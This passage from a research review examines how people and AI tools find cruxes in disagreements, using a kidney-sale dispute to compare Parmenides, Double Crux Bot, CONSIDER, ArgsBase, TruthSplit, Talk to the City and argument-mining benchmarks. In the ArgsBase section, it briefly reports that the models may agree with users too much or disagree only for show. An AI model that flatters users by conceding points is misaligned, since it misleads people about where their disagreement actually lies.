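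In a later exchange about the post, Lewis derived a test for false cruxes. If giving up a premise would mean giving up the conclusion entirely, a person can't consistently be more confident of the conclusion than of the premise. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a tax rise is bad, but only 60 percent sure that it would cause a recession, fails the test if they call the recession their crux. Lewis offered five-to-one odds that people who knew the method would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases.

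His rule is stricter than necessary, because changing your mind may only mean dropping to 50 percent confidence or below. Suppose someone has confidence p in the premise and would be at most 50 percent confident in the conclusion if the premise were false. Their confidence in the conclusion then can't exceed p + 0.5(1 − p), which is (1 + p)/2. For p = 0.6 the ceiling is 80 percent, so Lewis's example still fails, but someone 75 percent sure that the tax rise is bad would pass. Passing doesn't prove that a premise is a crux, but a system could use the test to rule out some bad candidates with little effort.

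Two people who taught double crux at CFAR thought that Lewis underestimated how common cruxes are. One said that many considerations may depend on a single background assumption. For example, someone may have plenty of evidence that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of it becomes irrelevant if they learn that they are on the Moon. The other, Sabien, replied that most people don't arrive at their views by carefully weighing evidence, but switch suddenly and collect supporting reasons afterwards, so one reason often far outweighs the rest.

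There is little evidence on how often cruxes occur. Lewis mentions CFAR data in which about half of the participants found a double crux, but they had chosen to attend a workshop on reasoning. The kidney survey by Elias and colleagues is more informative, though it tested only one premise, the number of extra transplants. That premise was a crux for fewer than one in five respondents.

### Judgement before reasons

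If Sabien is right that people often collect their reasons after taking a position, a reconstruction could accurately list reasons that make no difference to that position. The best-known evidence that people reason this way comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia.

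*The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the students heard three stories and received two requests. One story was the Heinz dilemma, about a man who steals a drug to save his wife, and the researchers expected students to weigh the considerations on each side. The other two were about incest and cannibalism. The requests were to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls. For the incest and cannibalism stories and both requests, the researchers expected strong reactions that the students couldn't explain.

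In the incest story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer played devil's advocate and could point to the contraception if a student mentioned inbreeding, or to the happy ending if a student mentioned emotional harm. Haidt describes many people as running out of reasons but still insisting that the act was wrong, which he called moral dumbfounding. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 percent of the students said the act was OK at first, and 32 percent at the end.

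This interview closely resembles a search for cruxes. A facilitator would also ask, "Would you still object if nobody were harmed?", and most of the students in effect answered yes. If we take their answers at face value, harm was not their crux, and neither was anything else they could name.

Royzman and colleagues doubted that the students had ever believed the story was harmless. They asked 24 students of their own to rate its claims from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, these students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but about 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

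The researchers then interviewed 28 more students, 21 of whom disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. None of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed sides. The students did drop most of their reasons, going from an average of 2.0 on a prepared list to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as though no harm would occur.

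The same thing could go wrong whenever a system asks someone to imagine that a premise is false. A person may say that they would oppose kidney sales even if the operation were perfectly safe, because they don't believe it could be. The system would then rule out safety as their crux when it might be the crux. Before relying on the answer, the system should ask, as Royzman and colleagues did, whether the person was able to believe the supposition.

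In their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. They excluded students who doubted the act was harmless or who thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. That left 14 students with no apparent reason to object, four of whom had objected anyway. After follow-up interviews, only one still objected without being able to resolve the inconsistency.

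McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason is not the same as basing a judgement on it. Someone who won't go swimming because it's too much effort may agree when a friend adds that the beach will be crowded, but the crowd is not why they said no. In three online studies, with 110, 111 and 502 participants, about 18 percent chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Among participants who were eligible under Royzman's criteria, none of 14 chose it in the first study, 2 of 20 in the second and 9 of 84 in the third.

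But in each study those criteria also excluded more than half of the people who said there was nothing wrong with the act. These people endorsed a reason to condemn the act but didn't condemn it, so the reason can't have been decisive for them. McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded only people who both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words. By this standard, 8 of 52, 9 of 61 and 52 of 294 eligible participants (about 15 to 18 percent) were dumbfounded.

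McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied the harm principle elsewhere, by asking about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study applied it consistently. I think this test is too strict, since a person can object to siblings risking their relationship without objecting to rugby, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower harm principles. The distinction between endorsing a reason and volunteering it is more useful. If a system shows Daniel a premise and he agrees with it, that is weak evidence that the premise matters to him, especially since people in choice-blindness experiments defend choices they never made. It would be better to ask for his reasons before showing him any.

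Dumbfounding occurs across different stories and outside Western student samples. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) repeated the interviews using four scenarios, and participants admitted having no reason in 17 percent of cases. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found rates between 9 and 38 percent, depending on the scenario, in Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern and North African samples. Rates were 11 to 19 percent for the Heinz dilemma and 19 to 26 percent for a dilemma about pushing someone off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Neither dilemma is about a harmless taboo, so dumbfounding could also arise in ordinary moral disputes.

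Most people who condemn an act offer a reason, but we can't tell from these studies how often that reason is decisive. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgements at different times and found, discouragingly, that people changing their minds in response to reasons could not easily explain the changes. Asking people for reasons may itself change their views. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences.

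None of this rules out cruxes, because a crux doesn't have to be where a view came from. Even if Daniel disliked organ sales before he thought they were exploitative, that belief is his crux if giving it up would now change his mind. It isn't his crux if he would just find another reason to oppose them.

### Disagreements with nothing underneath

People who say "it's just wrong" may be stating a rule rather than failing to find a reason. Royzman and colleagues found that students who made such statements about Julie and Mark were more likely to think that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. But when they asked students with that view to explain it, about 71 percent appealed to bad consequences for people in general, so even a rule that looks basic may rest on another premise.

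Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would remain after both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and corrected any errors in their reasoning. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, thought he had found a case. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he described children playing roughly with captured birds, which often died, while adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why their reaction differed from his, such as a belief that birds feel no pain. He found none and concluded that the difference was probably one of basic attitude.

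Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that such a conclusion is very hard to establish. Two groups can describe an act in the same words but understand it so differently that they are not judging the same thing. Members of a culture also disagree among themselves, so an observer has to decide whose view counts as the Hopi view.

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that some moral disagreements are fundamental. They drew on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into attitudes to honour in the American South. In one experiment, employers received letters from a fictional job applicant with a criminal record. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones if he had killed a man who provoked him over his fiancée, but not if he had stolen cars. Doris and Plakias saw no obvious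 factual disagreement that would explain the difference. A sceptic could still suggest one, for example that southerners are more likely to believe an unanswered insult invites further attacks.

Larger comparisons face the same difficulty. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* criticises a study of eight small-scale and two Western societies, which found that a person's intentions affected moral judgements much more in some societies than in others. This variation would be a basic difference in values only if people in all ten societies understood the cases the same way.

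A fundamental disagreement can still have a crux. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on every fact about who would sell a kidney and why, but disagree about whether consent under financial pressure is good enough, and neither can say anything more about it. The claim that such consent is good enough can be their double crux. A correct tool should name it, list the factual differences and misunderstandings it has checked for, and report that it found nothing deeper. It shouldn't claim that nothing deeper exists, since Brandt's critics could always propose another explanation. It also shouldn't keep looking until it attributes to Ruth a theory of autonomy she has never held. A system built on Sabien's method risks doing this because the method's last step is to look for another crux beneath the one just found.

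### Agreement without shared reasons

Sometimes it may be better not to look for a crux. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. One person wants to protect an endangered species because we have duties to nature, another because an ecosystem depends on it, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Judges can agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a general theory of the law. Sunstein thinks keeping quiet about deeper reasons often helps people live together, because they can settle a practical question without rejecting anyone's basic convictions.

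The surgeon and the libertarian from the last section are in this position. They back the same kidney bill, though only the surgeon thinks it exploits the poor. A system that set out their reasons side by side could start a quarrel between them without helping the bill. But their agreement is fragile. If Congress had to decide whether to exclude the poorest sellers, the surgeon might insist on it and the libertarian might refuse. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes need to discuss their underlying reasons.

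The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer give a reason to bring such differences into the open. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), they argue that people who will never agree on values or policy can still reach a meta-consensus, an agreement about the legitimate grounds of their dispute. Each side may recognise the other's values as legitimate, or accept that a disputed factual belief is credible. Daniel could rank protecting the poor above autonomy and still take autonomy seriously.

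People may also reach a meta-consensus about the options. For example, they might all place the options on the same line, from a total ban to an open market, and each like an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. Majority votes between pairs of options then can't form a cycle, such as a ban beating a tax credit, the tax credit beating a market, and the market beating the ban.

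Naming a crux can help people reach this kind of agreement or get in the way of it. Telling Ruth and Daniel "You both care about poor sellers and about their freedom to choose, but you disagree about whether financial pressure spoils their consent" gives them a shared description of their dispute, while telling them "Ruth doesn't mind exploitation" does the opposite. Sunstein's warning applies mainly to people who already agree on what to do, since silence can protect that agreement, but Ruth and Daniel don't yet agree.

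### When there is a crux to find

A person has a crux if giving up one premise would change their conclusion, with their other beliefs kept as fixed as possible. The premise counts as a crux even if they can't defend it with anything deeper.

Often no single premise would change a person's mind if they gave it up, but some combination would. The person then has contributing reasons but no single crux, as Daniel does when exploitation has a weight of 4 and his other three reasons have a weight of 2 each. A system should report the smallest combinations that would change his mind or, if it can't work them out, the reasons that contribute most. Calling exploitation his crux would wrongly imply that he'd support payment once someone had answered that objection.

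If someone can really imagine every reason they offer being false, and would still keep their conclusion after giving those reasons up, their position has neither a crux nor a set of contributing reasons. Only the verdict remains, such as "paying for kidneys is just wrong", and the system should say that it found no crux. A general rule like "nobody should sell parts of their body" is different, because it also applies to hair and blood plasma, so its holder can use those cases to check whether they believe it. The dumbfounding studies suggest that "no crux" will be the right answer for a minority of people, but not a tiny one.

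## How do the existing tools look for cruxes?

Before language models, software could not predict where someone would object to an argument, so it had to present the argument in fixed steps and have people pick the step they rejected. Newer tools use a language model for much of this work, and they differ in how often they check the result with the people whose views they describe.

### Marking the step that someone rejects

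*PARMENIDES* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) describes a website on which a government could justify a policy and citizens could mark the parts they disagreed with. The site puts every justification into the same practical reasoning scheme. *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation* (Cartwright and Atkinson) states the scheme this way: given the current circumstances, we should take an action because it will produce new circumstances that achieve a goal, and the goal promotes a value.

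Ruth's case for the kidney tax credit fits this form:

- Circumstances: Patients are dying while they wait for a kidney.
- Action: Congress should pass the tax credit.
- Consequence: More people will donate.
- Goal: Fewer patients will die waiting.
- Value: Life.

An opponent can ask a critical question about each part of the scheme and each link between the parts, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether the goal promotes the value, or whether some other action would do as well. Cartwright and Atkinson count 16 such questions. The 2006 paper lists 15 kinds of attack, or 34 counting their variants.

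The Liverpool group first wrote a program that let people choose among these attacks. Casual users found choosing the right attack almost as hard as putting their objection into words. Parmenides therefore takes everyone through the same screens and mostly asks them to agree or disagree with statements. It starts with the values, and the session ends for anyone who rejects all of them, on the ground that the two sides have too little in common to continue. Everyone else says whether the policy's results would promote those values, whether the policy would have those results, whether another action would achieve them, and whether the description of the current situation is right. Users can tick "not applicable" if they reject the assumption behind a question. In the example about invading Iraq, someone who thought Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction could not sensibly say whether an invasion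 would remove them.

Parmenides would easily record Maya's objection to the tax credit, because she would disagree that more people will donate. Daniel's objection is harder to record. He values life and accepts that the tax credit would bring in more donors and save patients, but he objects that it would also exploit the poor, which damages a different value. Atkinson and colleagues include this kind of attack in their list of 15, but it isn't among the six kinds that the critique screens cover. Daniel could agree with every statement on those screens and still oppose the policy. Parmenides would record his reason only if he went on to the optional second stage, where users build a proposal of their own.

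The critique screens miss cases where both sides accept the same values but rank them differently. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for value disagreements, because that is how Bench-Capon describes them. The site would do better if Ruth's proposal also appealed to autonomy. Daniel would then see a question about whether letting people sell a kidney promotes autonomy, and he could answer that it doesn't when the seller is desperate for money. The site can find this double crux, about consent under financial pressure, only if the proposal's writer happened to include the right value.

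Cartwright and Atkinson later added tools for analysing the answers. They wanted to improve on petitions such as one to repeal Britain's ban on hunting with dogs, which 43,867 people signed. That petition combined complaints about animal welfare, rural livelihoods, a neglected government enquiry and the prime minister's motives, so nobody could tell from a signature which complaints the signer shared. Their software splits the case for repeal into five arguments, each promoting its own value, and counts how many users accept each statement. If more users reject a statement than accept it, the software treats both the statement and the argument that relies on it as defeated. In a small demonstration, two users accepted that repeal would create jobs in the countryside and eight rejected it, so the argument from prosperity failed.

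Counting votes on each step separately can lead the software to report that an argument stands when every user rejects it. Suppose three users reject an argument, one because of the circumstances, another because of the consequences and the third because of the value. Each statement still wins by two votes to one, so the software counts the whole argument as accepted.

Parmenides also doesn't ask users whether a step they reject matters to them. Omar and Maya would both reject the claim that more people will donate, but only Maya would change sides if a trial proved them wrong. Atkinson and colleagues were satisfied that ordinary people could use the site and that it identified points of disagreement, but they reported no trial results. Cartwright and Atkinson were still planning large field tests.

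### Tools for one or two people

The Double Crux Bot asks whether a point matters to the disagreement. Its makers built it on OpenAI's GPT during a 2023 residency programme, for use in the chat services Slack and Discord. The bot helps two people spell out their reasoning and searches for a double crux, a claim that would reverse each person's view, or make them much less confident in it, if they changed their mind about the claim. In the makers' example, two colleagues disagree about adopting a code of conduct. One thinks that a badly enforced code could be counterproductive, and the other thinks that even an unenforced code would improve the culture. The double crux might be whether codes of conduct need enforcement.

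The makers warned that the bot was less useful for conflicts of interest and for personal ethics and values. When a reader said the example seemed to contradict this, one of the makers replied that both colleagues want a better workplace and disagree about how to get it. By that standard, the bot suits Ruth's dispute with Maya about the supply of kidneys, but not her dispute with Daniel. The counterfactual question works for either dispute, so the limit may have more to do with what happens after the pair find their crux. Daniel and Ruth may have no evidence to look up, as Maya does about supply. The makers judged the beta version by users' feedback. They shut down the hosted bot in May 2025 and no longer actively maintain it, though the code is still public.

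A more recent prototype, CONSIDER, is meant for the disputes that the bot's makers advised against. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tool for topics such as abortion, immigration and war, on which people may avoid talking to opponents because the social consequences are too great. Users argue with a language model instead. This is intended to help them understand their own values better, whether or not they move towards the other side.

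The user starts a session by choosing a topic and narrowing it to something specific, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. An AI agent then asks what they believe, which values or reasons lie behind the belief, and how strongly they hold it. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects. A second agent reads the summary and writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent won't give up, specific claims, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. A third agent argues from that profile. It is instructed to work out where the two positions differ, and whether they differ over a fact or over which moral commitment should come first. Afterwards, other models analyse the transcript for points of agreement and disagreement, signs of intellectual humility, and how much weight the conversation gave to concerns such as autonomy,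 harm and fairness.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues fix the opponent's profile in advance because a model that improvised might just reverse the user's own wording or drift towards agreeing with the user. This keeps the opponent consistent, but it also means the profile determines the opponent's crux. If Daniel used CONSIDER, he might meet a defender of kidney sales who cares only about property rights in one's own body. He could find exactly where he and this opponent disagree and still know little about Ruth's views.

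Daniel's own side of the dispute gets a better check, since he has to approve the summary. But Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that regular users could gradually adopt the system's vocabulary for their values. The approval step only partly guards against this, because people readily endorse reasons they would not have volunteered, as the dumbfounding experiments showed. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify such risks. Nobody has yet tested whether it clarifies people's values or helps them in later arguments with others.

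ArgsBase also has one person talk to language models, but as a group discussion. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a version in which two models take part alongside the user, a third moderates, and a fourth reads along and updates a side panel. The panel shows a summary, points of agreement, open questions and an argument map.

The open questions come closest to cruxes, but their prompt covers any issue that remains unresolved or needs more discussion. Ruth and Daniel could leave the exact risk of the operation unresolved even though neither would change sides over it. The map has a more basic problem because its prompt covers each claim and the premises that support it, but not the claims that attack it. The calculations from formal argumentation theory all require those attacks.

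Twelve people tried ArgsBase and filled in a questionnaire. All of them found it easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives. One complained that the models sometimes agreed with the user too much, and Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may try to please people or disagree only for show. If a model concedes a point to please the user, the panel could list that point as settled. The study did not check the lists or maps against what participants thought.

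In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) propose a system that maps students' claims while they write, without a chat interface. As a student drafts an answer to a set question, one agent maps its claims and another asks questions about the answer. In their example, a student writes that shared documents are confusing, and the agent asks whether the confusion comes from working together or from the complexity of the document. This is close to asking for a crux, since a student who blames the complexity has no reason yet to oppose collaboration. After students submit their answers, a third agent merges the maps into one for the whole class, with links back to each student's text. Bhatia and colleagues leave evaluation of the design to future work.

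### Comparing worldviews and comparing values

Other tools try to describe differences in values directly. TruthSplit, by Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), compares how people with different worldviews would judge the same written argument. Its developers wrote six profiles, including a libertarian, a religious conservative, an ecological social democrat and a communist. Each profile lists weighted core values, definitions of contested words, assumptions, and rules for making decisions. The user submits a text and picks up to three profiles. The system extracts the text's claims and premises, scores how well they fit each other and each profile, and has a language model explain what someone with each worldview would conclude and why.

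A model then sorts the differences into four kinds, and the kidney dispute has an example of each:

- Value conflicts set one value against another, as when Ruth appeals to autonomy and Daniel to the protection of the poor.
- Definition differences arise when people use one word in two ways. "Exploitation" can mean an unfair price or the wrongful use of a person.
- Assumption gaps are differences in what people take for granted, such as Maya's belief that payment would drive out unpaid donors.
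- Priority differences arise when people share values but rank them differently. The transplant surgeon and Daniel both care about saving lives and protecting sellers, and they disagree about which comes first.

This checklist is useful because each kind calls for a different response. Defining a term can settle a dispute within a minute, while testing an assumption may require a study. But the line between value conflicts and priority differences is blurry. Ruth probably also cares about the poor, and Daniel about autonomy, in which case their value conflict is also a priority difference.

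Stieger and colleagues asked three philosophy students and 52 other people from academic settings to assess the system. The larger group rated the divergence analysis 4.07 out of 5 for how well they understood it, but the study did not test whether the analysis was correct. The profiles are also open to dispute. Their scores on 16 ideological dimensions correlated only modestly with the philosophy students' ratings (r = 0.33), and in 39 percent of cases the students' ratings differed from each other by at least five points on a ten-point scale. Even a perfect profile of libertarianism would describe a type of person, so it might miss the crux for a particular libertarian who supports kidney sales.

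In moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should answer a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. If a participant gives a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what they would attend to when choosing, and writes up the answer as a value. Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and say whether that person has become wiser. These judgements link the values into a graph. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest.

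Ruth might tell the chatbot that she considers whether a seller has thought the decision through, while Daniel might say he considers whether the seller has any other way out of debt. Both might agree that Daniel's question is wiser to ask about someone who is about to lose their home. That would narrow their dispute to less desperate sellers. But it wouldn't reveal what would change either person's mind about the tax credit, and the method isn't designed to. Other AI mediators have different aims. For example, the Habermas Machine drafts statements that a group can endorse, and Sway guides conversations between students who disagree.

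### Finding the claim that splits a crowd

Talk to the City summarises what large numbers of people say in surveys and interviews. Its standard reports group similar claims by topic and put the most common ones first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that adds a search for cruxes. For each subtopic, a language model receives a list of claims, each with the name of the person who made it. Its instructions are to write a new statement that would best split the participants into two groups, assign each participant to "agree" or "disagree", and explain its reasoning.

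The prototype then compares the resulting cruxes in pairs, using what the developer calls a controversy matrix. For each pair, each speaker scores 0 if they agree with both claims or disagree with both, 1 if they agree with one and disagree with the other, and 0.5 if their opinion on either is unknown. High totals are meant to identify the pairs on which opinions diverge most.

The score depends heavily on wording. Ruth, Daniel, Maya and Omar split evenly over whether payment exploits the poor. If "payment exploits the poor" is paired with "payment does not exploit the poor", all four agree with one claim and disagree with the other, so the pair scores 4, the maximum. If the first claim is instead paired with "payment takes unfair advantage of the poor", and all four treat the two as equivalent, the score is 0, even though the dispute is the same. A pair on which nobody has expressed an opinion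 would score 2, more than a pair on which each person gives the same answer to both claims.

The developer tried the prototype on essays about the future of AI, using seven to ten authors at a time. In one high-scoring pair, the claims were that AI development should put safety and ethics first and that advanced AI will mainly benefit society. Someone could easily accept both. The developer suggested that the underlying question was whether the risks can be fixed and, if they can't, whether the benefits make them worth accepting. That question sounds much more like a crux than either claim, but the developer had to work it out from the pair. Other cruxes nearly duplicated each other, and some of the less popular subtopics had two speakers or fewer. There was no formal evaluation.

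In its most instructive result, the prototype wrongly attributed someone else's opinion to Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI. It put her in the "disagree" group for one crux because she had supposedly claimed that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment and contributing to it. The developer traced the claim through the logs to a sentence in her essay, which was part of a list of other people's opinions that she was discussing.

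Talk to the City links every claim to an exact quotation, but that would not prevent this mistake, because the quotation was real. Readers need enough of the surrounding text to tell whose opinion it is. The mistake is also likely to affect careful writers most, since they spend more time setting out views they reject. If Daniel wrote "Supporters say that adults have a right to sell their organs" before explaining why he disagreed, a system could count him among the supporters. In this case, the developer knew the writers' views well enough to notice odd results and could trace the error in the logs. An organiser with thousands of survey responses from strangers would have less reason to check.

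It is unclear whether the current product includes the crux search. AIObjectives' *Talk to the City*, the project's code page, describes a tool that arranges similar claims into a tree of topics and subtopics. The September 2025 copy of the page does not mention cruxes, though a short introduction could leave out an optional feature.

### Dividing a group and deciding a view

*Finding cruxes in T3C* defines crux claims as those that best divide people's views, and gives the example of claims that determine which side of a debate a speaker takes. These are different properties, because a claim divides a group if some members accept it and others reject it, whether or not it is a crux that decides any member's view.

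The claim that payment exploits the poor divides our four people perfectly, but it decides the view of only two of them:

| | Accepts that payment exploits the poor | Supports payment | Would switch sides after changing their mind about exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | no | yes | yes |
| Daniel | yes | no | yes |
| Maya | no | no | no |
| Omar | yes | no | no |

The claim that payment would increase the supply of kidneys also splits them evenly, with Ruth and Daniel against Maya and Omar. Ruth's and Maya's views on payment depend on this claim. A search for the most even split would rank the two claims equally, and neither split matches the one over payment itself, which only Ruth supports.

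A claim can also decide someone's view even if no one disputes it. Daniel's belief that most sellers would be short of money is a crux for him, but Ruth shares it. A tool that looks only for disagreements would miss it, even though changing the policy, for example by barring poor people from selling, might win his support. A double crux must be a claim that two people disagree about and that decides each person's view.

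Of these tools, only the Double Crux Bot is designed to find decisive claims, and it handles two people at a time. Talk to the City looks for claims that divide real speakers, while TruthSplit does the same with invented speakers. CONSIDER looks for the point that divides a user from a generated opponent. Parmenides and ArgsBase collect disputed steps and open questions, any of which might be decisive for somebody.

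The searches for dividing and deciding claims could work together. After Talk to the City proposed the claim about exploitation, it could ask each of the four people whether changing their mind about that claim would change their view of payment. Ruth and Daniel would say yes, and Maya and Omar would say no. An organiser could then bring Ruth and Daniel together to discuss exploitation, and give Maya the evidence on supply.

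## How accurately can AI extract the arguments people state?

Finding a crux depends on extracting people's arguments accurately, as Talk to the City's mistake about Katja Grace showed. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, premises and the relations between them from text. Language models now do it fairly well on short, clear arguments but much less well on long texts and conversations.

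### From a paragraph to a map

Suppose Daniel writes this about the kidney tax credit:

> My uncle waited four years for a kidney. Supporters say payment would shorten the queue, and they may be right. But the people who line up to sell will be those who can't pay their rent, and that is exploitation.

An argument-mining system first has to find the passages that contain the argument, which probably excludes the sentence about his uncle. It then labels each passage as a claim or a premise. "That is exploitation" is a claim, and "people who can't pay their rent" is a premise for it. Finally, it decides whether one statement supports another, attacks it or is unrelated to it, a task called relation classification. The premise about rent supports the charge of exploitation, which attacks the case for payment. The remark about the queue supports payment, even though Daniel wrote it.

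*Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found two main designs. Some systems do the extraction tasks one after another, so a developer can inspect each stage. Others produce the whole argument map at once, which takes less computing but makes mistakes harder to trace. The studies name and define the tasks differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

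Researchers score a system by comparing its output with labels chosen by people, who usually settle their differences by majority vote. Accuracy, the share of labels that match, can be misleading when one label is very common. If 90 of 100 pairs of statements are unrelated, a program that always answers "unrelated" is 90 percent accurate but identifies none of the 10 related pairs.

F1 combines precision, the share of reported items that are correct, with recall, the share of all correct items that the system reported. With precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If a debate contains 12 attacks and a system reports 10, of which 6 are real, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

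### Finding the passages

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a step-by-step system on OpenAI's GPT models. It lists the argumentative passages, picks out the main conclusion, and asks which other passages support or attack it. It then asks the same question about each passage it has just linked. They tested it on AAEC, a collection of persuasive essays by students, and AbstRCT, a collection of abstracts from medical trials. These are the F1 scores out of 100:

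| | Finding passages | Linking passages it found itself | Linking the correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (AAEC) | 33.0 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| Medical abstracts (AbstRCT) | 59.7 | 20.8 | 51.5 |

Linking improved greatly when the researchers supplied the correct passages, so they concluded that finding passages was the main bottleneck. But the scoring counted a passage only if it matched the annotators' version exactly, and a link only if the passages at both ends did. If the system had started Daniel's question at "who" and the annotators had started it at "But", every link to that question would have been counted as wrong. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted passages that were about 60 percent similar, F1 for finding them rose to around 82 on the essays and 68 on the abstracts.

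A missing "but" does little harm in a search for cruxes. The 22.9 is more worrying, because it means the system linked the essays' passages poorly even when it had exactly the right ones. The essays are much longer than the abstracts, which probably made the task harder.

The system did better on 42 short arguments from a textbook, most of them not much longer than Daniel's paragraph. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5 percent of cases and got about 81 percent of the links right, counting only arguments in which it had found at least two of the textbook's passages. But textbook authors choose arguments with a clear structure, and Daniel's might not have one. The maps also varied considerably when the researchers reran the system, so any crux drawn from them may also be unstable.

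In conversation, the relations between statements seem to be the harder part to extract. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested systems on the BBC's *Question Time*, Reddit threads about the 2016 US presidential debates, and players' talk in a mystery game. They attributed most of the difficulty to relations that speakers leave implicit or that depend on context. On Reddit and in the game, about a quarter of the relations joined statements at least three sentences apart.

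This may be consistent with the result on essays and abstracts. In the conversation study's main comparison, a passage counted as a match if it overlapped the annotators' version by at least half, so fewer of the errors came from misplaced boundaries. The study also used fairly small open models (12 to 14 billion parameters), and larger ones might follow a conversation better.

### Claims, premises and the habits of a dataset

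In *Swiss4Arg*, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagree when labelling claims and premises. They used the official brochures for 53 Swiss national votes, which already sort the reasons into "why yes" and "why no". Twelve students, three for each national language, labelled every segment as a claim, a premise or neither. All twelve chose the same label for only about 30 percent of segments, and most disagreements were between claim and premise.

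GPT-5.4, given no examples, made the same kind of mistake. In each language it labelled roughly 500 of the 1,789 premises as claims, and its macro F1 was 0.556. SwissBERT, a language model the researchers had trained on other brochures from the same collection, reached 0.859.

Confusing claims with premises may do little harm to a search for cruxes if the system still links each statement to the right ones. For example, "Adults may choose for themselves" is a premise in Ruth's case for payment, but it is also a claim that she could defend with further premises.

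SwissBERT's lead might also disappear on other kinds of text. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) used 17 datasets to train four models of the same general type to recognise argumentative sentences. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on every other. The best models averaged a macro F1 of 0.79 on the datasets they had trained on. In tests on unfamiliar datasets, 97 percent of scores were below that average, and 62 percent were below 0.65.

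Feger and colleagues then deleted punctuation and words such as "the", "against" and "because", which removed about half the words in each sentence. One sentence about transport became "increase routes people transport easily". Three of the four models scored almost the same as before, although losing "because" and "therefore" should have lowered their scores sharply if they had learned how arguments work. They seem to have relied largely on which topics tended to appear in argumentative sentences in a particular dataset.

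Part of the problem is that the datasets define arguments differently. One relies on five cue phrases, including "so" and "I agree that". Training on several datasets at once helped somewhat. Feger and colleagues did not test large language models, which can attempt to extract arguments without such training. They also did not test the classification of relations. Even so, a developer who trains a system on student essays should test it on kidney disputes before relying on it for them.

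### Judging support and attack

AI systems score highest when asked which side of a topic an argument is on. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two datasets. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0 percent of the time on UKP, which contains sentences about eight topics such as abortion and gun control, and 91.9 percent of the time on Args.me, a collection of arguments from debate websites.

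The gap has several causes. UKP has three possible answers (for, against and no argument) and Args.me has only two, so random guessing would score 33 percent on UKP and 50 percent on Args.me. Always giving the most common answer would score about 56 percent on UKP and 61 percent on Args.me, based on the label counts in the samples. Args.me also supplies the thesis that each argument is about, while UKP gives only a topic, so the researchers had to work out what "for" meant.

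Even a score of 91.9 percent is weak evidence that a system could draw Ruth and Daniel's map. The system could correctly mark "that is exploitation" as being against payment without working out whether it is an objection to Ruth's claim about saving lives or to her claim about free choice.

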